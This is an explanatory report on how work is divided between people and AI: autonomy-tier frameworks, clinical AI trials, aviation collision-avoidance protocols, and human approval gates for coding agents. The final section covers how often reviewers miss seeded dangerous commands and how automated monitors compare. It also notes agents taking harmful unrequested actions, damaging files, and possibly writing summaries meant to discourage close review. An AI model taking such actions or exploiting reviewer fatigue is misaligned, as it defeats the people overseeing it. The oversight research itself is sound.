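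The same constraint appears at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started building tools to keep track of the agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in the company's agent sessions came from agents waiting for a person. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) reads the Anthropic study as a new case of the effect that safety researchers have described since the 1980s. He also notes that the study never discusses whether an idle agent costs the business anything. This matters because a company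 that treats waiting agents as waste will pressure the people who check their work.

Some of the new work falls on people who never chose to use the AI. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, a 2026 interview study of an agent in live workplaces, found that some of the participants' colleagues had to fix the agent's mistakes and clean up shared documents and chats.

Responsibility can also create work. When a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the result, that person has to monitor the machine, which Neogi and colleagues count as an additional task. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers in a similar position, who had to explain consequential decisions that an AI had made. A deployer who hands a task to an AI should therefore schedule someone to monitor it and check that this person can actually intervene.

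### HAIF: autonomy by track record

Control can also move back and forth between the operator and the system during the work. In adaptive automation the system decides when to switch, as when a fighter aircraft's collision-avoidance system takes over just before the aircraft would hit the ground. In adaptable automation the operator decides. Studies comparing the two generally favour leaving the choice to the operator, according to the National Academies committee, although there are few such studies and a busy operator may have no time to choose.

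A deployer needs a slower procedure too, for deciding over weeks or months how much independence the AI has earned. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes one for teams that plan their work in short cycles. HAIF stands for Human-AI Integration Framework. It gives each type of task an autonomy tier, which is a level of independence with its own rule for checking:

- At Tier 1 a person does the work with the AI's help.
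- At Tier 2 the AI produces the output, and a person reviews all of it before anyone uses it.
- At Tier 3 the AI's output goes out directly, and people check a sample afterwards. Teams without past data start with 20%.
- At Tier 4 the AI works independently within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit the work from time to time.

Four inputs determine the tier. Structuredness is how well the team has defined the task. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. The consequence of error ranges from an easily corrected internal mistake to legal, financial, safety or reputational harm. Demonstrated capability is how well the AI has done this type of task for this team, and it starts at "unproven" even if the model has performed well elsewhere.

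| Structuredness | Verifiability | Demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
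| Low structuredness or low verifiability | | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

The AI never gets past Tier 2 on a task where errors have high consequences, however good its record. The matrix also omits seven of the 36 possible combinations of the first three inputs. For example, it has no row for a well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI's record is only emerging.

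A task type must spend at least three cycles at Tier 1 before promotion to Tier 2, five at Tier 2 before Tier 3, and eight at Tier 3 before Tier 4. With two-week cycles, moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. For each promotion, the error rate must also be below the tier's threshold, with no critical errors, and the team must confirm that it can staff the checks at the next tier.

The team demotes a task immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles above the threshold, or when too few people remain to do the checking. Any member can demote a task without asking permission. Bara deliberately made demotion easier than promotion because pressure to deliver tends to make teams delegate more to the AI.

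Bara illustrates the framework with an imagined six-person software team. During the full review at Tier 2, a reviewer catches AI-written code that passes its tests but breaks a business rule. At Tier 3, the team samples two tests from a set written by the AI and finds both correct, but a test that nobody sampled gives false reassurance. The team raises its sampling rate from 15% to 25%. It also moves user documentation back to Tier 1 because the AI's drafts needed so much rewriting. One developer mentions not having written a test from scratch for three months, so the team schedules some practice without AI.

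Even in this example, the team gave the AI more freedom than the rules seem to allow. The team started the documentation at Tier 2, although the closest row of the matrix gives Tier 1. It also let the AI help with a script that changes live customer data, although the closest row allows no AI. Real teams will presumably make similar exceptions. Under HAIF, teams are supposed to keep a register of what they have delegated and why, which should at least make such exceptions visible.

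Nobody has tested HAIF in the field, and Bara describes its cycle counts and sampling rates as reasoned estimates. HAIF also fits long conversations poorly because they don't produce one distinct output to approve or reject, as when a consultant works out a strategy with an AI over 40 exchanges.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 hands acne prescribing over to an AI in stages. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

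The AI begins at level 5 on the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used and moves to roughly level 7 at patient 101. From that point, a physician who finds a mistake can still correct the treatment, but the patient may already have started it. In HAIF, this is a move from Tier 2 to something close to Tier 3.

HAIF would allow that step only if a wrong prescription had no more than medium consequences. Utah can reasonably argue that this condition is met, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Limiting what the AI can do reduces the harm from each mistake, starting with the first patient, before the AI has a track record.

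The stages also depend on the number of patients, whereas HAIF's depend on the number of cycles. A statistician can learn much more from the number of patients.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the AI's true error rate is *p* and a reviewer checks *n* cases. The chance that none of them contains an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

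*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

| Cases checked without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect record over the first 100 patients in Utah would therefore still be compatible with an error rate near 3%, and a perfect record over 500 with a rate near 0.6%. Rare harms are even harder to detect. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500.

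Sampling after that has limited power, so a week with no errors in the sample is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the physician checks 40 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, the sample contains no errors in about 67% of weeks. The physician would have to check 299 prescriptions, which takes seven to eight weeks, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

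The same arithmetic shows a weakness in HAIF. Bara's imagined team produces three of its larger pieces of code per cycle, so after three clean cycles it has only nine pieces to judge by, and the true error rate could still be 28%. The team also produces five tests per cycle. At a 20% sampling rate, it would check one test per cycle and could promote the AI to Tier 4 after eight clean cycles. That is only eight checks, and the true error rate could still be 31%. A team that adopts HAIF should require a minimum number of checked cases as well as a minimum number of cycles.

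Small samples can also make a good AI look unreliable. Suppose the team tolerates a 2% error rate, checks 40 outputs per cycle, and has an AI whose true error rate is 1%. One error in 40 is 2.5%, so the AI exceeds the threshold in about a third of cycles. If it has to stay under the threshold in each of eight cycles, it has a 4% chance of promotion. If the team instead adds up all 320 checks and allows up to six errors, the chance is about 96%. HAIF doesn't specify which calculation to use. Adding up the checks seems better for promotion. For demotion, a team can reasonably react to individual cycles, since a false alarm leads only to some extra reviewing.

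All these figures hold only if the reviewer notices every error. A physician who noticed only half of them would have to double the limits in the table, to about 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. The figures also hold only if later cases resemble earlier ones, so a record of simple acne cases shows little about how the AI will perform on patients with several skin conditions. Finally, the AI has to stay the same, and a new model version may perform differently.

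### What reallocation has achieved

The Swedish MASAI trial is the best evidence that moving work between people and an AI can be worthwhile, because it compared two divisions of labour directly. Reserving the second reading for women with the highest AI risk scores cut the reading workload by 44%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports 338 cancers detected in the AI-supported group and 262 in a group of about the same size without AI support.

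Finding more cancers at screening doesn't by itself show that screening has improved, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. In their 2026 results, Gommers and colleagues therefore compared rates of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading. The 12% reduction reported in headlines is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse by more than 20%, and it did.

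The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from sorting the women by risk and how much from the AI's marks on the images. It used one AI system in one country. It also had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made that comparison in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI. Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

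That average is now mostly of historical interest. The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones, and only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In most of the others, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. The meta-analysis therefore gives reason for caution about that common division of labour, but provides little evidence about designs like MASAI.

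Later field evidence suggests that the design matters a lot. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an AI checked clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted only when it found a possible problem. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. In this design the clinician works first and the AI checks, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In Chen and Stratton's software firms, by contrast, agents produced more work for the same people to review, and most of the gain never reached finished software.

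### How companies redesign jobs

Most deployers change roles without a trial or a formal framework. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising work around the AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for their variety, so the results don't represent the economy as a whole. The interviewees also judged the value themselves, and Anthropic has an interest in positive findings. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what companies tried than of how well it worked.

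Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes companies that widened jobs. Some merged product management, design, development and testing into one position, while others gave one person responsibility for a customer from first contact to after-sales service. Fewer handovers should mean fewer misunderstandings, but merging jobs can also remove a check, because a tester who did not write the software may notice things that its developer overlooks.

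Interviewees for *The impact of artificial intelligence on enterprise software user roles* (2026) likewise expected jobs to broaden and overlap, and new specialist roles to emerge in overseeing and coordinating AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that heavy users seemed to be moving toward delegating work, supervising it and combining the results.

Other companies moved people to work that the AI had not sped up. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and compile a progress report for clients. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about more important problems. Faisal reports that companies also moved staff to code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. Moving people to code review looks sensible, given what happened to review times in Chen and Stratton's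 firms.

A law firm changed a role because AI could write the first draft of some documents, so junior lawyers no longer learned by writing them. Junior and senior lawyers now review the AI's drafts together. This takes more of the senior lawyers' time than reviewing alone, and it is still unknown whether it teaches junior lawyers as much as drafting did.

Redesign can also fail because staff gain nothing from it. One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped to double each reviewer's output. Managers found it hard to persuade people to take on twice the work, and considered offering gift cards. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten. Without a measure of missed errors, managers can't tell whether the fast reviewers are more skilled or just less careful, so they don't know whether others should copy them.

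According to Huxiu, 55% of the AI uses for which interviewees described a clear benefit increased the company's output, and only 7% directly benefited employees. Some employees hid what they had automated. One executive suspected that staff kept quiet so they could walk their dogs in the ten hours a week they saved. Hidden automation is a serious problem for any scheme like HAIF, whose register depends on people reporting what they have delegated. If a deployer responds to each report by adding work or cutting a job, its register will soon omit much of what people delegate.

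### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result, but only under certain conditions. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and mistakenly overturns a share *w* of the right ones. Review reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's wrong answers and overturns 2% of its right ones. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, review removes 3 errors per 100 cases and adds 1.9, so the error rate falls to 3.9%. If a better AI errs in only 1% of cases, a reviewer with the same accuracy removes 0.6 errors per 100 cases and adds almost 2, so review raises the error rate to about 2.4%.

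These numbers are invented, but the mechanism may explain some of the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better at the task than the human. One remedy is to send disagreements to a second person or a further test instead of letting the reviewer overturn an answer alone. Most mistaken objections would then delay the result without changing it.

Some tasks avoid the problem because checking an answer is easier than producing it. Bara's example is a developer who couldn't write the best sorting algorithm but can confirm that one works. When nobody available can check the work, Bara recommends automated tests or formal proofs over "performative human review". If neither is possible, the team should not delegate the task at that tier. The advice suits software but is harder to apply to a diagnosis or a hiring decision, because nobody can write a conclusive test for those.

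A reviewer who is less skilled than the AI may still have information that the AI lacks. A pharmacist might learn from a conversation that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, which even a highly skilled AI could not infer from an out-of-date record. It makes sense to give such a reviewer the specific job of looking for missing information, since a general instruction to approve or reject asks them to set their judgment against the AI's, which will usually be better.

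People are also useful when something happens that the designers didn't foresee. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. The study includes only incidents that pilots resolved, so it doesn't measure how often they fail. Still, it shows that a pilot who flies less precisely than an autopilot can be worth having on board, provided the job gives them enough practice and information to take over.

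People can also keep the decision about what the AI works on. One chief technology officer in the 58-company interviews called Claude a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends so much on taste. That may change within the next few models. But even if an AI made such choices well, the company would still have to decide which risks to accept.

Finally, a deployer can judge the AI by what happens later. The MASAI researchers counted the cancers that appeared after a clear screening result (interval cancers), and such a count is valid even if no radiologist is better than the AI. But a hospital that relied on interval cancers alone could take two years to discover that it had given the AI too much of the work.

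## Writing and revising the team's protocols

Once a hospital has decided which scans the AI sorts and which ones the clinician checks, its protocol should also cover what happens when the two disagree overnight or the AI stops working. Teams tend to leave these instructions out because nobody needs them on an ordinary day.

### What a protocol has to settle

Researchers who study people working with partly independent machines call this kind of protocol a working agreement. The parties fix in advance who does which task, when a task changes hands and when a person may override the machine. Neighbouring air traffic control centres have long signed similar letters of agreement with each other. For the invented scan team, the agreement could fit on one page:

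| What the protocol settles | The scan team's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may start the AI | The shift lead, after it has sorted ten test scans correctly |
| Who may stop it | Anyone on the shift, at once and without giving a reason |
| Who may override it | One clinician can move a scan up the list. Moving a scan down takes two. |
| What triggers an escalation | The AI can't process the image, the patient is younger than the AI's approved age range, or a scan has waited 50 minutes |
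| What information goes with it | The reason for the escalation, what the AI marked and where, how long the scan has waited, and what nobody has checked yet |
| Who prevails in a disagreement | The more urgent rating stands until a clinician has read the scan |
| What happens when the AI is unavailable | An alarm sounds, all scans go on one list in order of arrival, and the shift lead calls in a second reader |

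The rule on disagreements favours urgency because a patient can die if a scan is read too late, whereas reading it too early wastes only a few minutes. The rule works only if disagreements are fairly rare. If clinicians moved half of the routine scans to the urgent list, they could no longer use that list to decide what to read first.

An escalation also has to reach a particular person. Bara requires every AI output to have a named human owner, because a case that the AI passes to "the team" can easily go unhandled while everyone assumes a colleague has it.

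In *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) divided an agreement into six elements so that a disaster-response robot could reason about it: who owes an action, to whom, under what condition, what must then happen, how long the agreement lasts, and whether the parties have accepted it. "The AI alerts the clinician when a scan has waited 50 minutes" covers the first four. The other two are easier to forget, and an agreement with no end date can remain in force after the software version it was written for has been replaced. The robot adapted as intended in tests, which shows that a machine can act on such an agreement, but not that rescuers do better with one. A student thesis, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, extends the approach to more than two parties. Its agreements specify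 whom to involve, how to notify them and whether a task passes from a person to the robot.

Even experienced people can lose track of roles that seemed clear when written down. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes NASA simulator studies of this problem. In one, ten two-pilot crews dealt with unexpected problems both side by side and from separate stations. When apart, the pilots seemed less sure who had control of the aircraft and whether the other had finished an action. In another, crews talked more and shared more of the information they needed when a display showed who was responsible for what.

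A third study tested handovers with 35 airline pilots working from the ground. Their performance did not differ between flights they had been following before trouble began and flights they took over with no background except a brief message that the flight needed help. This is encouraging for teams whose members take over from an AI only occasionally, but the pilots also had cockpit displays, shared charts and a tool that recommended airports, so the study doesn't show that a short message is enough by itself.

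The NASA group wrote 13 "plays", each dividing the work between the operator and the automation for a particular kind of event. When the operator chose a play, a checklist appeared with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. Only the operator could carry out the final action. The National Academies committee considers such methods promising but wants more research on how they affect skill, training and the team's resilience.

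### Two aircraft and two sets of orders

Aviation has the best-documented case of a protocol that failed to settle whose instructions take priority. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision is imminent, orders the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on two approaching aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, but pilots, like people who work with AI, can get opposite instructions from a machine and a colleague when they have no time to ask why.

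On January 31, 2001, a trainee controller in Tokyo mixed up two Japan Airlines flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system, then ordered the 747 to climb and a nearby DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, and so did the DC-10. The 747 dived under the other aircraft at the last moment, and 100 of the 677 people on the two flights were injured. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that the captain ignored the order to climb because he had already started down, could see the DC-10, doubted that the 747 could climb well at that altitude, and assumed that the controller had complete information.

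Seventeen months later, the same conflict killed 71 people over Überlingen. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

- With 43 seconds left, a controller in Zurich told a Russian Tupolev to descend because a Boeing 757 was approaching at the same altitude.
- With about 35 seconds left, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both descended.
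- With 13 seconds left, the Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio, but the controller did not take in the message.
- With 8 seconds left, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster. It was still descending.

The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned that the alarm had priority.

The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the TCAS alarm. Either rule would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended.

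There are still good reasons to prefer the alarm. TCAS issues an order only when the usual ways of separating aircraft have failed, and it coordinates the two crews, which the controller in this case could not do. According to FlightGlobal, it also has faster and more accurate data than the controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly. But these reasons depend on having only seconds to act, on the machine having better data, and on an unnecessary climb doing little harm, so they don't support a general rule that the machine prevails. The scan team, for example, usually has time to ask a second reader.

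The Zurich control room also had no adequate protocol for working without its usual tools. During maintenance that night, technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, which disabled a visual conflict warning. BFU calculated that this warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for the controller to separate the aircraft. Nobody had told the controller that it was off, and nothing on the screen showed it. The main telephone system was down for maintenance and the backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who had seen the conflict coming could not get through. The manual required someone to warn neighbouring centres about the telephones but did not specify who. A technical expert was standing by to help the controller, who mistook the expert for another technician.

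### Why a known ambiguity lasted

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, had foreseen the conflict by August 1997, when its training guidance advised pilots to follow the alarm if a controller's instruction contradicted it. But pilots and airlines also relied on other documents, and BFU found that these were unclear or contradictory:

| Document in use in 2002 | What it told pilots |
|---|---|
| ICAO training guidance | Follow the alarm if it conflicts with the controller |
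| ICAO operating procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose what to do |
| ICAO equipment standards | A clear note about pilots who act against the alarm, in a volume of mostly technical specifications |
| Manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow its orders |
| Tupolev flight manual | Keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions matter most, and TCAS is an additional aid |
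| Boeing operator's manual | Never manoeuvre against the alarm |

This probably explains much of the delay. Readers of the training guidance could think the question was settled, while those who wrote the other documents could think it belonged in another document. The wording also protected people's authority, because an absolute duty to obey a machine takes a decision away from a professional who answers for the result. Even BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final say, but it added that in practice a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides.

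The near miss over Japan exposed the problem but did not lead to a fix in time. It looked in large part like a controller's mistake. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), investigators made interim recommendations that June to review communications between pilots and controllers, improve controllers' training, and study how pilots react to alarms. These were sensible, but none specified which order a pilot should obey. The final report asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots should comply with the alarm, which Fullbrook (2002) describes as giving the alarm precedence over the controller. The commission adopted the report on July 12, 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen.

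After that, the rule changed fairly quickly. BFU made its own recommendation in October. ICAO consulted its member states, and in March 2003 its council adopted an amendment that required airlines' manuals to include collision-avoidance procedures and training from November 27 of that year. The revised procedures require pilots to follow the alarm even against a controller's instruction, and forbid them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the alarm. They also give stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over TCAS. According to a note in the ICAO text, the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the alarm, so seeing another aircraft is a poor reason to disobey the alarm.

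### Revising a protocol before an accident

A deployer can make revision routine so that it doesn't depend on a disaster. Suppose random sampling shows that the scan team's hourly check now catches only half of the bleeds. The team could revise the protocol as follows:

1. The sampling result triggers a review. Other triggers could be a near miss, a new version of the AI, a staffing change, or a complaint that two rules conflict.
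2. Someone writes down the proposed rule next to the one it replaces. Here, "each hour, open the ten scans that have waited longest" replaces "each hour, look through the list".
3. The team checks the new rule for hazards, for example with STPA. If more than ten scans arrive in an hour, the newest will wait too long, so the team adds a rule for calling a second reader.
4. The team tries the new check for four weeks. A second reader promptly reads every routine scan, which protects patients and shows how many bleeds there were. At four a week, there should be about 16. If the clinician finds 13 of them, the result is convincing, because a check that catches only half would do that well about 1% of the time.
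5. Everyone on the rota practises the new check, including on an unusually busy list. The National Academies committee recommends training people and the AI together, with rare and unexpected cases included.
6. The department issues a dated version and removes every copy of the old one.
7. It sets a review date three months ahead, or sooner if the AI changes.
8. It decides who may reverse the change and what happens then. Since the old check missed half of the bleeds, the way back can't simply be the old check. A second reader would have to read the whole list until the team found something better.

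Aviation could not have used the fourth step, because having some airlines obey the alarm while others obeyed the controller would have recreated the conditions that led to the Überlingen collision. A rule that works only if everyone follows it can be tested safely only in a simulator, and it has to take effect everywhere on the same date. The same applies to reversing the rule.

A clear rule can also leave gaps in the rest of the protocol. ICAO's procedures require controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre. Over Überlingen, the pilot's report came 23 seconds after the alarm, so BFU recommended sending alarms to controllers automatically. Crews also don't always follow the rule. In an incident that Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, a crew began to obey the alarm and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within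 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

### Evidence that a protocol changes outcomes

The best evidence comes from hospital shift changes and concerns only human teams. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues tested a handover protocol called I-PASS with trainee doctors at nine hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats back the main points. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23% after the protocol was introduced, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that healthier patients explain the improvement. Spoken handovers took about as long as before.

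The study compared periods before and after the change, without a randomised control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Besides the checklist, the hospitals introduced training for doctors and had senior colleagues observe their handovers and give feedback, so a deployer who copied only the five headings would be testing a different intervention.

I-PASS may transfer only partly to an AI. An AI can easily fill in the first four parts, and the list of unfinished actions seems especially useful to a person who takes over. The last part, in which the receiver repeats the plan back, is more doubtful when the receiver is an AI. A doctor who repeats a plan correctly has probably understood it, but a language model can summarize a plan accurately and still act differently later. Checking the AI's first few actions would be safer than relying on its summary.

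There is much less evidence on teams that include AI agents. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers 24 guidelines based on an expert workshop and 93 empirical papers. The guidelines include telling teammates what the agent can and can't do, correcting agents that stray from the team's goals, and auditing the team periodically. Ten other experts thought the guidelines could help prevent problems, but the study did not measure whether teams that used them made fewer mistakes.

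The 2025 study of Nairobi clinics found fewer errors, but it tested the tool as a whole, so the results don't show how much the rule of interrupting only for possible problems contributed. There is also little evidence on how well protocols hold up over time. rmednitzer's online essay *Behavioral Contracts for Human-Autonomy Teaming* cites a 2022 review in which all 76 experiments used simulations, and reports finding no research on how working agreements degrade or when teams need to renegotiate them.

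### Adding rules and removing them

A sceptic would expect people to work around most of these protocols. People already bend rules, as Rasmussen argued, and adding rules gives them more opportunities to do so. Bara expects resistance to be strongest when the AI seems to be working well, because extra checks are hardest to justify then.

Events in the Zurich control room support the sceptic. Controllers were required to read the directives about the maintenance work, but neither of the two on duty had. The manual required an approach controller to give undivided attention to an arriving aircraft, yet one person was handling an arrival and all the other traffic. Managers had known for years that one controller often worked alone at night. Another directive would probably have been posted on the bulletin board with the others and gone unread.

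Organisations are usually advised to remove rules as well as add them, and this seems right for rules that take time every day. Suppose a clinician has 10 minutes an hour for checks, but the protocol requires 14. The clinician will skip something, probably the most tedious check, and the department won't know which. If the department wants to add a three-minute check, it should first decide which seven minutes of existing checks to remove. ICAO simplified its procedures in this way in 2007. Pilots now report instructions from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) only when these require them to depart from their clearance, and one standard phrase has replaced separate ones for climbing and descending.

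The objection is much weaker against a rule that settles a rare conflict. A rule that pilots follow the alarm when it contradicts the controller takes no time on an ordinary flight and gives them nothing to work around, so its main burden is training.

Rules for rare conflicts are the easiest to remove by mistake, because they seem to do nothing. If a conflict arises about once in five years, about 82% of annual reviews will find that nobody used the rule for it in the past year. Before deleting such a rule, a team should therefore look up which hazard it was meant to control and check whether that hazard still exists. The team can do this only if someone wrote down the reason for the rule when it was adopted.

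## What human review and approval catch

The most common safeguard in a human-AI team is an approval gate, a point at which the AI must wait for a person to allow an action. Gates are easy to add, and they make a named person responsible for every step. But a gate helps only if that person would notice a bad action, and a long list of approvals can't show whether they would. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

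### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used a coding agent in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The swapped command was a seeded error, a known mistake placed in the work to measure how often reviewers catch it.

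Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The results overlapped as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's check missed, so putting a tester behind it would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16. This kind of prompt is therefore unlikely to help much if a deployer is relying on people to catch what the software misses.

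Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain that fall but not the whole problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them, and they may have been less careful than usual. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands each side would have stopped, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If people who clicked quickly got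 through more prompts than careful readers did, part of the fall reflects who reached the 50th prompt. These problems could change the size of the gap between people and software, but probably not its direction, at least for commands that are obviously dangerous.

Anthropic's records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Many have chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

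The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

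### Why people miss dangerous requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent itself wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Their position paper relies heavily on earlier research into automation, but its argument fits what the testers did.

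Dangerous requests are rare, which makes careful reading feel pointless. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 100 a day, the developer will see a dangerous one about once a month. At 20 seconds per request, finding it takes about 11 hours of careful reading. Approving any of the other 1,999 without reading it does no harm and gets the work moving again sooner.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A tool that adjusts its permissions based on a user's past approvals may therefore be responding only to the user's fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, models could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage close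 review.

The prompts also interrupt other work, and the person who answers has to remember what the agent was doing and why. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared agents to children who show the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. The text of the prompt often doesn't help. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some cases involved both).

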